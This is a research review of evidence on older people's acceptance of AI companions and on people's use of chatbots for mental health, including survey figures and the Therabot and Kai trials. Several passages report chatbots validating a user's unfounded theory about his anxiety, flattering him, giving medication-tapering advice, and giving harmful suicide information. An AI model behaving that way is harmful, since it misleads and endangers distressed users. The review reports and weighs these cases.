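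Participants thought the robot could support lonely older people, and they felt some sense of social presence. Whether they found it acceptable depended a good deal on how quickly it replied, how well it took turns and how much control they had over it. They said its conversation lacked depth and did not always suit them, and they worried about privacy and about robots replacing human contact. Faster software can fix slow replies, but it can't do much to reassure someone who fears that her family will use the robot as an excuse not to visit.

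The apparent agreement between the London and Osaka participants is partly a result of the method. The researchers drew their themes from the larger London group and then sorted the Osaka interviews under the same headings, so any concern specific to Japan would be easier to miss.

MeBo is the clearest example of a companion that people enjoyed more than they wanted to have. Rahman and colleagues tested the finished system with another 20 Americans, aged 66 to 78, in 90-minute video sessions.

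The testers acted out a year with MeBo, playing a fictional 65-year-old called Alex but drawing on their own memories. On five-point scales, they rated enjoyment 4.24 and sociability 4.12. Intention to use was lowest, at 3.92.

That average is still well above the midpoint, but while seven of the 20 participants gave the highest possible score for intention, another seven were at or below the midpoint. One man, who already used Gemini or ChatGPT on his morning walks, could imagine using MeBo instead. Others were hesitant because they worried about what might happen to their data or feared that people would come to depend on MeBo. All 20 had just spent an hour and a half with a friendly researcher who was paying them $30, so their true interest may be lower.

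Low loneliness might also explain why someone would enjoy MeBo but not want to keep it. The testers averaged 4.35 on UCLA-3 before the session, so most of them were not very lonely and could enjoy one conversation without feeling a need for more.

### "But obviously not for me"

A few of the testers said MeBo was for people who were isolated or had no friends or family to turn to. Satake's participants also saw value in the robot for lonely older people. This imagined user closely resembles the lonely older person in the Global Dialogues question. Older people can approve of a companion for that person without thinking the description fits them.

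Neven (2010), in *But obviously not for me*, studied this response among older people who were testing a prototype health robot. The designers imagined a user who would both need and want the robot. The testers imagined a lonely person who needed care and company, and they presented themselves as healthy, independent people who were there to help. This let them enjoy the robot without counting themselves among the old and needy. Neven interprets this as resistance to a stereotype, and argues that designers who ignore it risk making things that older people refuse to use. The designers in his study did not change their idea of the user.

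Ten years later, some older adults responded the same way to robots that cannot talk. Hudson, Ungar and colleagues (2020), in *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 65 and over who had received a robotic cat or dog in the post. Those who interacted little with their pets typically described the ideal owner as lonely, inactive and older, with dementia and limited mobility. A man in his 90s thought a pet would be nice once "your brain gets a little mushy", but added, "I don't think I'm to that point yet."

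He may have been right. Someone with a clear head and a busy week has little use for a mechanical dog, and he can say so without being ashamed of his age. Hudson and colleagues lean towards this explanation. Their participants had the pets at home, with no researcher watching, and the active ones who thought themselves a poor match also complained that the pets did too little. People with few social contacts tended to behave quite differently. They slept with their pets, groomed them, talked to them and often refused to lend them out. They also thought that other people in their position would benefit. (One sentence in the results describes the keenest owners as less lonely, but this contradicts the rest of the paper and is probably a slip.)

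All 20 of these people had reported being lonely before the programme sent them a pet, even those who later said that the pet was for lonely people. Some may have felt better by the time of the interview. Others may have been lonely in a way that a toy dog could not relieve. A widower who misses his wife's conversation, for example, could turn down the pet and still need help.

The Oregon survey supports the same conclusion. It asked respondents to imagine being lonely, which should have removed "I don't need it" as a reason for saying no, and more than two-thirds still expected no relief. But imagining loneliness is not the same as feeling it, and people with plenty of friends may be poor judges of what they would settle for without them.

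If lack of need were the main reason for refusing, lonelier people should be more willing to accept a companion. The evidence is mixed. Berridge and colleagues cite a survey from the pandemic in which lonelier people were more willing to buy a companion robot. The Bournemouth survey found almost no link between loneliness and willingness, though its question was mostly about practical help.

Some comments reflected stigma. Some of the most devoted pet owners advised future users not to worry about being thought "crazy", which suggests that they had worried about it themselves. One MeBo tester gave an unflattering description of who might find the product useful, speaking of "a lot of lonely women" who could not tell a machine from a live person.

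Lack of need and doubts about the product seem enough to explain most refusals. Stigma seems to affect how people word their refusals more than whether they refuse. Most people in these studies were not very lonely. Wolfe and colleagues' interviewees averaged 4.1 on UCLA-3, close to the MeBo testers' score, so their modest interest in emotional support is a poor guide to what a widow who scores 8 would accept. But interviews may understate stigma, because the people who most dislike the thought of being old and lonely are unlikely to volunteer to test a robot for lonely older people.

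## What do people use these systems for once they have them?

People mostly use chatbots to find information. About 40% of American adults use them for this, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for company. Older chatbot users ask for information as often as younger ones but are much less likely to look for comfort, which broadly fits what older people say they want. Some surveys appear to show far more emotional use, largely because they count more activities as social or emotional.

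### Information comes first at every age

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026. Pew asked the 49% who used chatbots whether they ever used one for each of nine purposes. The table shows the answers as percentages of all adults, including those who never use chatbots. The age breakdown comes from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

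| Purpose | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42 | 54 | 53 | 37 | 20 |
| Tasks at work (employed adults only) | 38 | 41 | 43 | 29 | 18 |
| Fun or entertainment | 25 | 33 | 36 | 20 | 7 |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24 | 34 | 34 | 18 | 5 |
| Medical advice | 20 | 27 | 25 | 17 | 11 |
| Diet and fitness information | 20 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 7 |
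| News | 13 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| Emotional support or advice | 10 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Companionship | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The figures for older people are lower in every row, but much of the difference is because fewer of them use chatbots at all. 23% of people aged 65 and over use them, compared with 66% of those under 30. Dividing each figure by the share of the age group that uses chatbots gives a fairer comparison. The results below are approximate because Pew's percentages are rounded.

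| Purpose, among chatbot users | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 82 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| Medical advice | 41 | 41 | 40 | 48 |
| Emotional support or advice | 30 | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| Companionship | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Among people who have ChatGPT, the age gap in seeking information disappears. Older users are as likely as young ones to look things up with it, and at least as likely to ask about a medical problem. The gap in seeking emotional support shrinks but remains large, with older users about a third as likely as the youngest to ask for it.

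Older users may not want comfort from a chatbot, as many told interviewers. They may also need it less, since loneliness is most common among teenagers, or they may have started using chatbots too recently to have tried it. Pew's survey cannot separate these explanations. The 1% of its 1,290 respondents aged 65 and over who use chatbots for company amount to about a dozen people, far too few to show who does this or why.

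The survey also leaves out much of what older people said they wanted, such as appointment reminders and emergency help. Pew's figures therefore confirm that people use chatbots more for information than for emotional support, but don't show whether they use them for practical support. Smart speakers, which can also give reminders, are as common among older Americans as chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% of people aged 65 and over had one at home, but did not ask what people said to the speakers.

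Among chatbot users of all ages, 72% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt. A much larger share of the public, 39%, expects chatbots to harm lonely people who use them. This gap must be partly because most of the users surveyed ask for recipes and facts, which are unlikely to affect a friendship.

### Why other surveys find so much more social use

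In May 2026, three months after Pew's survey, Elon University in North Carolina found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social or emotional purposes (Rainie and Husser, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*). The polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 people online, then gave a longer questionnaire to the 1,000 who qualified.

Most of the gap between 27% and Pew's figures comes from what people had to do to be counted. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report on the survey, lists seven uses: sharing thoughts and experiences, asking for advice on personal matters, seeking companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing situations, chatting romantically, and amusing or entertaining oneself. People who had done any one of these in the past six months were counted.

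The last of these uses, entertainment, includes many people who have no emotional interest in AI. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a limerick about his dog would count as an "AI companion user", the report's name for the whole group. Entertainment was also the most common of the seven uses, chosen by 66%. Among the roughly 80 people who used AI only a few times a year, the percentages for the other six uses add up to 56, so at least 44% of them must have qualified through entertainment alone. The screening questions therefore don't support the Imagining the Digital Future Center's (2026) claim that 27% of internet users had "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI.

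The individual answers are much closer to Pew's. Of the 1,000 people who qualified, 20% had used AI for company when they felt lonely. Since 27% of internet users qualified, that is about 5% of internet users, close to the 4% of adults in Pew's survey who use chatbots for companionship. Another question found that 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, or about 10% of internet users, and Pew found that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The questions were not identical, so such a close match is partly luck, but the two surveys clearly found similar levels of use.

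In a third survey from the same spring, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), an even higher share, 35% of 1,000 adults, said they had used an "AI companion app" at some time. That included 10% who had done so only once and 8% who called themselves frequent users. Many of the 35% were probably thinking of ChatGPT or a similar general-purpose chatbot rather than an app designed for companionship, since only 3% of adults in Pew's survey used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps.

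| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Using a chatbot for companionship | 4% of adults |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 10% of adults |
| Rainie and Husser | Any of seven uses in the past six months, including entertainment | 27% of internet users |
| Verasight | Ever having used an "AI companion app" | 35% of adults |

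Pew's figures are the better guide to how many people look to AI for company or comfort, because Pew named each purpose separately and sampled at random. Even Pew asked only whether people "ever" did these things, so a man who once complained to a chatbot about his divorce counts the same as one who does it every night.

### What the Elon users want, and how attached they are

Even in the Elon sample, which consists only of people with some social or recreational use of AI, more people had used it for practical help than for emotional support. Research was their most common use (72%), and 48% had asked for practical advice on everyday situations. Fewer had discussed their feelings (32%) or shared thoughts and experiences (29%). Two-thirds had at some time asked AI for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle.

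They also rated AI as more helpful for learning than for personal matters. It was very or moderately helpful for learning according to 82%, compared with 61% for talking about health problems, 50% for talking about mental health and 38% for problems in romantic or sexual relationships. The figures for the more personal topics are lower partly because Rainie and Husser included people who never raised those topics in the percentages.

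Many requests are both practical and emotional. One user asked a chatbot how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson. A researcher could reasonably classify that as a request for advice, but the grandparent presumably also wanted a better relationship with the boy.

Most of these users were not strongly attached to AI. When asked whether they would rather talk to AI or to friends or family, 59% chose friends or family, 11% chose AI and 27% valued both similarly. Another question was how much they would miss discussing personal matters with AI if that became impossible, and 24% answered a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Nearly a third (31%) considered AI a friend, and another 15% said it was more complicated than that.

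The 11% who prefer AI to friends or family make up about 3% of American internet users, and the 24% who would miss it a lot make up between 6% and 7%. These shares are small, but they still amount to several million people.

Age makes a large difference. The published tables divide people at 45, so the older group includes many who are still decades from retirement.

| Answer | 18–44 | 45 and over |
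|---|---|---|
| Used AI for company when lonely | 24% | 13% |
| Sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone | 46% | 22% |
| Tell AI things they would not tell other people | 45% | 28% |
| Would rather talk to AI than to friends or family | 13% | 6% |
| Would miss it a lot | 32% | 10% |
| Would not miss it at all | 26% | 56% |

The table's first two rows also show how much wording matters. Almost twice as many people agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone" as ticked loneliness on a list of uses. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and admitting to an occasional wish for company may be easier than listing loneliness as a reason for using a product.

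Attachment also varied with how much people sought out company. Rainie and Husser divided users into three groups by sociability and found that 23% of the least sociable would rather talk to AI than to friends or family, compared with 4% of the most sociable. Even among the least sociable, 43% preferred friends or family. Some of the rest may have had few people to choose from. One user wrote that they enjoyed having "someone" to chat with when bored and added, "I have no friends." Another, isolated by poor health, relied on AI for social needs.

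A few users described what was missing. One thought that revealing more to AI led to better conversations, as it does with friends. But this user also thought that giving to others was an important part of real relationships, and that AI got no sense of self-worth from how its user felt about it. This is close to Weiss's "opportunity for nurturance", the feeling of being needed. A user who can talk to a chatbot at any hour may still lack that feeling.

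### Teenagers and young adults

Younger people are more likely to use AI for company, but looking up information is still their most common use. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

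The 33% is nearly five times the 7% of Americans under 30 who told Pew they use chatbots for companionship. Age could account for some of the difference, as Gallup's oldest respondents were 22. So could nationality, because young people in the United States, Canada and the UK used AI less than those elsewhere, with about 20% using it daily compared with almost 40% in Brazil. The 68% who asked for advice are harder to interpret, since the advice could be about anything from which phone to buy to whether to leave a boyfriend.

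Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether the loneliness came first. Most of these young people also had friends, as around 93% of all those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, people most often rated the quality of AI companions as medium. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated it highly, but only 12% of the Poles did.

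Using AI for company may therefore mean something different for an older person than for a teenager. A 17-year-old can talk to a chatbot after school and still meet friends on Saturday, but for someone who lives alone and has outlived most of her friends, a chatbot conversation may be the only one she has that day.

### When older people turn to AI for comfort

Few older people seek emotional support from AI, but those who do can explain why. In *When Humans Don't Feel Like an Option*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine men and nine women aged 50 to 77 (average about 66). All of them had already used AI as a companion to express or reflect on their feelings, so the study doesn't measure how common this is. They talked mainly about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rather than companion apps.

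The simplest reason for using AI was the time of day. Several people used it around midnight, when they could not sleep and did not want to wake anyone. Others could find themselves with nobody to talk to at any hour. One woman described laughing at a television programme with nobody there to respond, because her son and daughter lived overseas and she could not call them at random. Another participant, who lived alone, worried that anyone they rang might not be available.

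Sometimes participants had friends and family available but did not want to burden them. The woman with children overseas avoided complaining to her son because he would think she was nagging. Others told their friends about light or resolved matters, but not about heavier worries. Some also thought a chatbot would be less biased than a friend, or less likely to judge them. One praised it for "always showing positive things", which is comforting but can also make a chatbot a poor adviser.

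The last reason was embarrassment. One participant said that older people want to save face and do not want to tell friends or neighbours about personal problems. Several valued AI as a private space, and one said that nobody could see what they were typing, which seems to have meant nobody they knew. In the Elon survey, 30% of users aged 45 and over had no trust at all that their conversations with AI were private. But people may reasonably worry less about a distant company reading their complaints than about a neighbour hearing them.

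Embarrassment may have discouraged some older people from wanting a robot designed for the lonely, but it encourages some to tell a chatbot what they would not tell a friend. General-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT may have an advantage here, because people also use them for everyday tasks such as homework, so using one does not mark a person as lonely.

Nearly all the reasons given in these interviews concern a particular moment or topic. Someone who would much rather talk to her daughter could answer the Elon question by saying she prefers people to AI, and still talk to a chatbot three nights a week because her daughter is asleep. How often people use AI for comfort is therefore a poor measure of whether they would choose it over a person. It may be a better measure of how often there is nobody they feel able to call.

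### Does practical use lead to emotional use?

People may start by asking an agent about the weather and end up talking to it about their grief. If so, an early preference for practical help would be a poor guide to how they will use it after a year. A few older people have described something like this shift. In *Understanding the Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults* (2021), four people, including retirement home residents in their 80s, talked about their smart speakers. One resident, Bessie, did not greet Alexa when she came in, but she relied on it every day for information and said "it just kind of grows on me". She felt that she was not alone with it there. Another, Frannie, said hers had become like a friend, especially when it read books aloud or played music.

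Bessie and Frannie liked having a voice in the room, which a radio can also provide. Neither spoke of confiding in the device or being consoled by it, so what they described was not quite emotional support. Clementine, who spoke to the same researchers, thought someone alone in a room all day, visited only by a nurse and the staff who brought meals, would become more attached. She had noticed that residents with physical disabilities often relied more on their speakers for social interaction.

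Posts by chatbot users suggest a similar pattern. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who turned to AI when they felt isolated, relied on it more over time, and gradually came to expect different things from companionship as a result. But many of them were looking for company from the start, so their accounts do not show that practical use leads to companionship. People whose relationship with a chatbot matters to them are also more likely to write about it.

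In the Elon survey, 44% of people who used AI daily had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 29% of those who used it weekly or monthly and 4% of those who used it a few times a year. Daily users were also far more likely to say they would miss it a lot (44%, compared with 14% and 6% in the other two groups). The survey covers a single point in time, so these differences could arise because practical use gradually becomes emotional, because people who like confiding in AI use it more often as a result, or because younger people do more of both. People who talk to a chatbot every day also have more chances to mention a bad mood.

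Pew's figures suggest that few older people who use chatbots for practical tasks have gone on to confide in them. Among chatbot users aged 65 and over, about 87% search for information and about 9% seek emotional support or advice. More may seek support later, because chatbot use among older Americans has grown since 2024 and some of these users must be new to it.

Records of the same people from their first day with an agent could show whether practical requests come before confiding. Even a clear sequence would be weak evidence that one leads to the other, because nearly everyone's first request is practical, including among people who wanted company all along. In a better test, researchers would give everyone the same agent but turn on its reminders and news immediately for a randomly chosen half and after three months for the rest. If the first half were confiding in it more by the end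 of those three months, the practical features would probably be the cause.

ElliQ would suit such an experiment because it combines reminders with conversation, and New York State's Office for the Aging has supplied it to older residents. The researchers would first need to decide what counts as social use. Suppose Ruth, from the earlier example, has 20 exchanges with an ElliQ in a day: five about the weather and news, five reminders, six rounds of a quiz and four chats about her day. If only the chats count as social, the share is 20%. Adding the quiz makes it 50%. If the robot also asks how she slept whenever it reminds her to take a tablet, someone could count the reminders too and report 75%. A manufacturer that holds the logs and wants to sell companionship has a reason to choose the highest figure, so someone else should define the categories in advance.

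A programme that gives everyone a robot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the robot makes people less lonely, however often they talk to it. Leaving out the people who gave up can also make its results look better. If 100 people receive a robot, 40 send it back, and 48 of the remaining 60 say they feel less lonely, the programme could truthfully report that 80% of its users felt less lonely, although only 48 of the 100 people who received a robot said so.

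## What do people with mental health difficulties accept, and does it help them?

People in distress mostly accept a chatbot for advice and coping techniques, and as something to talk to when nobody else is available. About two-thirds of those who have tried one say it was good for them. The public is far less willing to trust AI with therapy, and most German patients who had used a chatbot in a crisis found it unhelpful. Trials have found modest benefits, mainly for depression. But staff supported the chatbots in the largest recent trials, while people in distress mostly use ChatGPT or something similar without supervision.

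### Use among the general public

Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a Censuswide poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Use was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 64%, compared with 15% among those aged 55 and over.

King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) gives a lower figure. Of the 2,093 adults in its March 2026 survey, 373 (18%) had used a chatbot for mental health therapy or wellbeing support. The survey question described this use as either instead of or in addition to seeing a trained professional. Someone who had asked ChatGPT how to calm down before a job interview might never have thought of seeing a professional, and so might have ticked neither answer.

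More young Americans are seeking emotional help from chatbots. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. In it, 19.2% had sought help from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026), and most of them had told nobody.

Most users say chatbots help them. In the Mental Health UK poll, 66% of users found chatbots beneficial, 27% felt less alone, 24% said a chatbot had helped them manage difficult feelings, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. Among the 373 users in the King's survey, 68% thought using chatbots had been good for their mental health and 12% thought it had been bad. The wider public is more negative. 42% say that using chatbots for health advice is bad for people's mental health, and 31% say it is good.

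Some people in the same Mental Health UK poll reported serious harm. Of those who had used chatbots for support, 11% said this had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions; 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide; 11% said chatbot use had made them more anxious or depressed; and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. These groups may overlap. However, 21% said a chatbot had given them useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, such as details of helplines.

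These percentages are too uncertain to use as rates of harm. The poll had about 740 users, so 11% is about 80 people. If the psychosis figure were accurate, chatbots would have triggered or worsened psychotic symptoms in 4% of UK adults, several times the share who have a psychotic disorder in any one year. Some respondents may have had milder experiences in mind, and a few people in any poll answer carelessly, which distorts small figures more than large ones. Even if only a tenth of these reports were accurate, they would represent about 200,000 people.

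### Use among people with symptoms or a diagnosis

Use appears to rise with distress. In a study reported by Gawel (2026) in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those with severe psychological distress. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports University of Bath research in which students with the lowest wellbeing were more likely to rely on chatbots. People who feel worse have more reason to look for help, so neither finding shows that chatbots cause distress.

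The best figures for people with a diagnosis come from *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a survey of adults on their first visit to the psychotherapy outpatient unit of a university hospital in western Germany. All 812 patients in the analysis had at least one diagnosed mental disorder, and 30% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 217 who said how often, 118 did so weekly and 30 daily.

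In the German clinic, 46% of patients under 30 had consulted a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 60 and over (nine of 86). Patients with anxiety disorders were more likely to have consulted one than other patients, even after adjustment for age.

Among patients at the German clinic whose sex was recorded, 34% of women and 19% of men had consulted a chatbot. In the Mental Health UK poll, use was higher among men (42%) than women (33%), and the charity suggested that AI might reach men who would otherwise go without support. The German results do not contradict this suggestion, because men who avoid professional help would not have been at the clinic to answer.

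Many people use chatbots alongside treatment. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 349 Belgian users, including 73 psychology students. Of the students, 42 were or had been in psychological treatment, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist about the chatbot, so the therapist could not correct any bad advice it gave.

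None of the Belgian students talked to chatbots about their mental health daily, and more than two-thirds did so only rarely. They talked mainly about personal worries (77%) and situations in their social lives (58%). Only 12% wanted company or to feel less lonely.

### Why they choose a chatbot

Convenience is the most common reason in every survey. The table shows the main reasons as percentages of users. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

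| Reason | Mental Health UK | King's College London | Belgian students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability or ease of access | 41 | 46 | 63 |
| Long waits for services | 24 | 25 | – |
| Anonymity | – | 25 | 33 |
| Discomfort talking to friends or family | 24 | 14 | – |
| Cost of the alternatives | – | 11 | 19 |

The King's figures cover physical as well as mental health, and respondents could give at most three reasons. Another common answer was not knowing whether a concern was serious enough for a GP (39%). A man who has slept badly for three weeks may not know whether he is ill or just worried about work, and he can ask a chatbot without wasting a GP's time.

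Cost matters more in the United States, where many people pay to see a doctor. In a survey reported by HealthDay (2026), 27% of people who had recently used AI for information about physical or mental health said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not. Digital Health Insights' *One-third of adults are using AI chatbots to seek health information* (2026) describes a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which about one in five users had no regular healthcare provider.

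Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) suggests that overstretched services, which charities often cite, only partly explain why people turn to chatbots for their mental health. Among people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year, 60% had used them instead of formal support such as a GP or talking therapy. Of that 60%, 31% said they preferred AI, 18% could not get formal support and 11% said the available options did not meet their needs. More people therefore cited preference than lack of access, although some may have come to prefer AI after a long wait or a bad experience.

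In the King's data, about 56% of people who had used chatbots for mental health support had at some point done so instead of seeing a professional, which supports Mind's figure of 60%.

People like chatbots partly because chatbots do not seem to judge them. Of the Belgian students, 47% found it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person. In the Reddit posts analysed in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, people also valued unburdening themselves without imposing on anyone, much as older users valued being able to talk without worrying their children. People used Therabot, an experimental therapy chatbot, more at times such as the middle of the night, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

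A chatbot feature that appeals to one person can harm another. Lily Shervington, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), told Mind that when a chatbot answers with further questions, it feeds the cycle of her illness. Someone with mild stress might find the same questions helpful.

### Where they still want a person

People accept chatbots most readily for information and self-help. The German patients said they used them for general psychological help, help with a particular disorder, information and everyday tasks. They rated the experience positively overall.

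Users value being listened to, but few seem to want AI to be their only listener. In Mind's survey, 84% said it was important to have support or advice from a human alongside AI tools. The most common concern in the Mental Health UK poll was the lack of human emotional connection (40%), ahead of inaccurate or harmful advice (29%) and privacy (29%).

The public is more reluctant to accept AI for therapy. King's asked whether people trusted a doctor or AI more with various clinical tasks, and the share choosing doctors was highest for psychological therapy, at 78%, with 5% choosing AI. But King's did not ask people to choose between a chatbot and nobody, which is usually the choice for someone awake at 2 a.m.

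In a YouGov poll from May 2024, misdiagnosis was the most common worry among Britons who were familiar with mental health chatbots, with 64% concerned about it. A majority (55%) preferred such chatbots to be part of existing services, while 18% preferred them to stand alone. Opinion may have changed since, as many more people have now used a chatbot.

It can be hard to tell information from treatment advice. In a discussion paper for the Centre for Mental Health, a UK charity, the patient advocate David Gilbert describes cutting his dose of an anti-anxiety medicine and asking ChatGPT whether his symptoms could be due to withdrawal (Gilbert, in *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*). It replied that withdrawal was common even after such a cut and referred him to academic papers. It also gave treatment advice by suggesting how to plan further reductions.

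Over the following weeks, Gilbert asked for more and more reassurance. ChatGPT offered some relief through routines and mindfulness exercises, and praised his courage. It also elaborated on his theory that his eye movements caused his anxiety, which no doctor or therapist had taken seriously. When he showed this to his therapist, she or he told him to stop using ChatGPT. Gilbert later went back to it for feedback on a daily log of his activities and feelings, and still finds it useful. His account shows that the same tool can both help and mislead a person within weeks, though not how common this is.

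Users rate chatbots worst for help in a crisis. Of the 197 German patients who answered a question about using a chatbot in a personal crisis, 121 had done so, and 82 of those (68%) found it unhelpful. Diel and colleagues let patients decide what counted as a crisis, so the answers could cover anything from a break-up to suicidal thoughts.

The German result probably differs from the reports of British users who said a chatbot had helped them avoid a crisis because everyone in the German study had gone on to seek psychotherapy. People whose crisis passed after a conversation with ChatGPT would be less likely to do so, so the German figure probably overstates how often chatbots disappoint people in general. It is still worrying because it describes the people who most need help.

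### The Therabot trial

Users' satisfaction with a chatbot is a poor measure of whether it improves their health. The first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot, which composes its own replies instead of choosing from a script, tested Therabot. Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States had been developing it since 2019 and trained it on expert-curated therapy conversations.

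The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reviews the trial, which included 210 adults who had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 were randomly assigned to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk every day for four weeks, and they could continue without prompts for another four.

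The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale from 0 to 27 on which higher scores mean worse symptoms. The table shows the average change in score from the start of the trial.

| Time | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 | 3.5 points |
| 8 weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 | 3.7 points |

Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, which researchers usually call a large effect.

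Dartmouth's announcement emphasised a 51% average reduction in depressive symptoms, measured against users' own earlier scores. Over eight weeks, people on the waiting list improved slightly more than half as much as users did, so about half of the users' improvement would probably have happened without Therabot. The remaining 3.7-point improvement is still worthwhile. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but the trial could not test that comparison because it assigned no participants to a therapist.

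Participants also knew whether they had the chatbot, which can affect how people rate their own symptoms. About 60% had a university degree, and the volunteers may have been unusually open to AI. Roughly a quarter were already receiving medication or psychotherapy.

Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative AI was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health care. Therabot was still in testing in July 2026, and Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company to bring it into use, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

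### Comparisons with group therapy and ChatGPT

In a larger trial in Israel, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*) assigned 977 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, 12 weekly sessions of group therapy or a waiting list. Kai runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines open conversation with exercises from several therapies.

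The groups differed most clearly in anxiety. On the GAD-7, a scale from 0 to 21, Kai users' average score fell from 7.2 to 6.3 after 12 weeks, while the average rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in both the group therapy and waiting-list groups. Among students who started above the usual clinical cut-off for anxiety, 57% of Kai users were below it after 12 weeks, compared with 10% of those in group therapy and 7% on the waiting list.

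The group therapy did not reduce anxiety more than waiting did, so Kai's advantage over it does not show that a chatbot is better than a therapist. Each therapy group had about 20 members and met for 90 minutes a week, whereas Kai was available at any hour and adapted to each user. On depression, Kai did better than the waiting list by 1.9 points, but its small advantage over group therapy was not reliable. Neither treatment helped with post-traumatic stress.

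Kai's users also improved only slightly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on anxiety and depression. Much of the gap between them and the students on the waiting list arose because the waiting-list students got worse. Lonelier students gained more, apparently because they used Kai more. The loneliest spent about two hours a week on it, twice as long as the least lonely.

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports very similar results for 995 students. It appears to describe the same trial, so it should not count as a second confirmation. HCPLive noted that Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. That is a reason to want an independent trial, even though an assistant with no ties to the company handled the randomisation.

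Only one of these trials, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), tested a general-purpose chatbot. It randomly assigned adults to ChatMind (a therapy chatbot), ChatGPT or no treatment, and its analysis covers 147 people. Three times a week for three weeks, people in the ChatGPT group talked to it about whatever was bothering them.

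Both chatbots reduced PHQ-9 depression scores compared with no treatment, ChatMind by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression. People were more likely to complete all their sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%).

Kuta and colleagues designed their pilot to detect only very large effects, so it could easily have missed a modest difference, and the similar results do not prove that the two work equally well. The pilot is still evidence against assuming that a general-purpose chatbot cannot help, or that a product must be better because its makers call it therapy.

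Reviews that combine many trials suggest that chatbots modestly reduce depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations in depression across ten studies, but essentially no effect on anxiety across eight. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes an analysis of 18 trials that found benefits of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. Kai's strongest result, on anxiety, therefore differs from most earlier research.

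Many of the older trials tested scripted chatbots. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined trials with adolescents and young adults. Taken together, chatbots of all kinds reduced depression by 0.43 standard deviations. The estimate for generative chatbots alone was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

### Why these results do not carry over to everyday ChatGPT use

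Most people who turn to AI for mental health support use general-purpose chatbots rather than specialised products like Therabot or Kai. Among users in the Mental Health UK poll, 66% had used general-purpose chatbots and 29% had used products designed for mental health. Gilbert notes that Woebot, one of the most studied mental health chatbots, has left the market.

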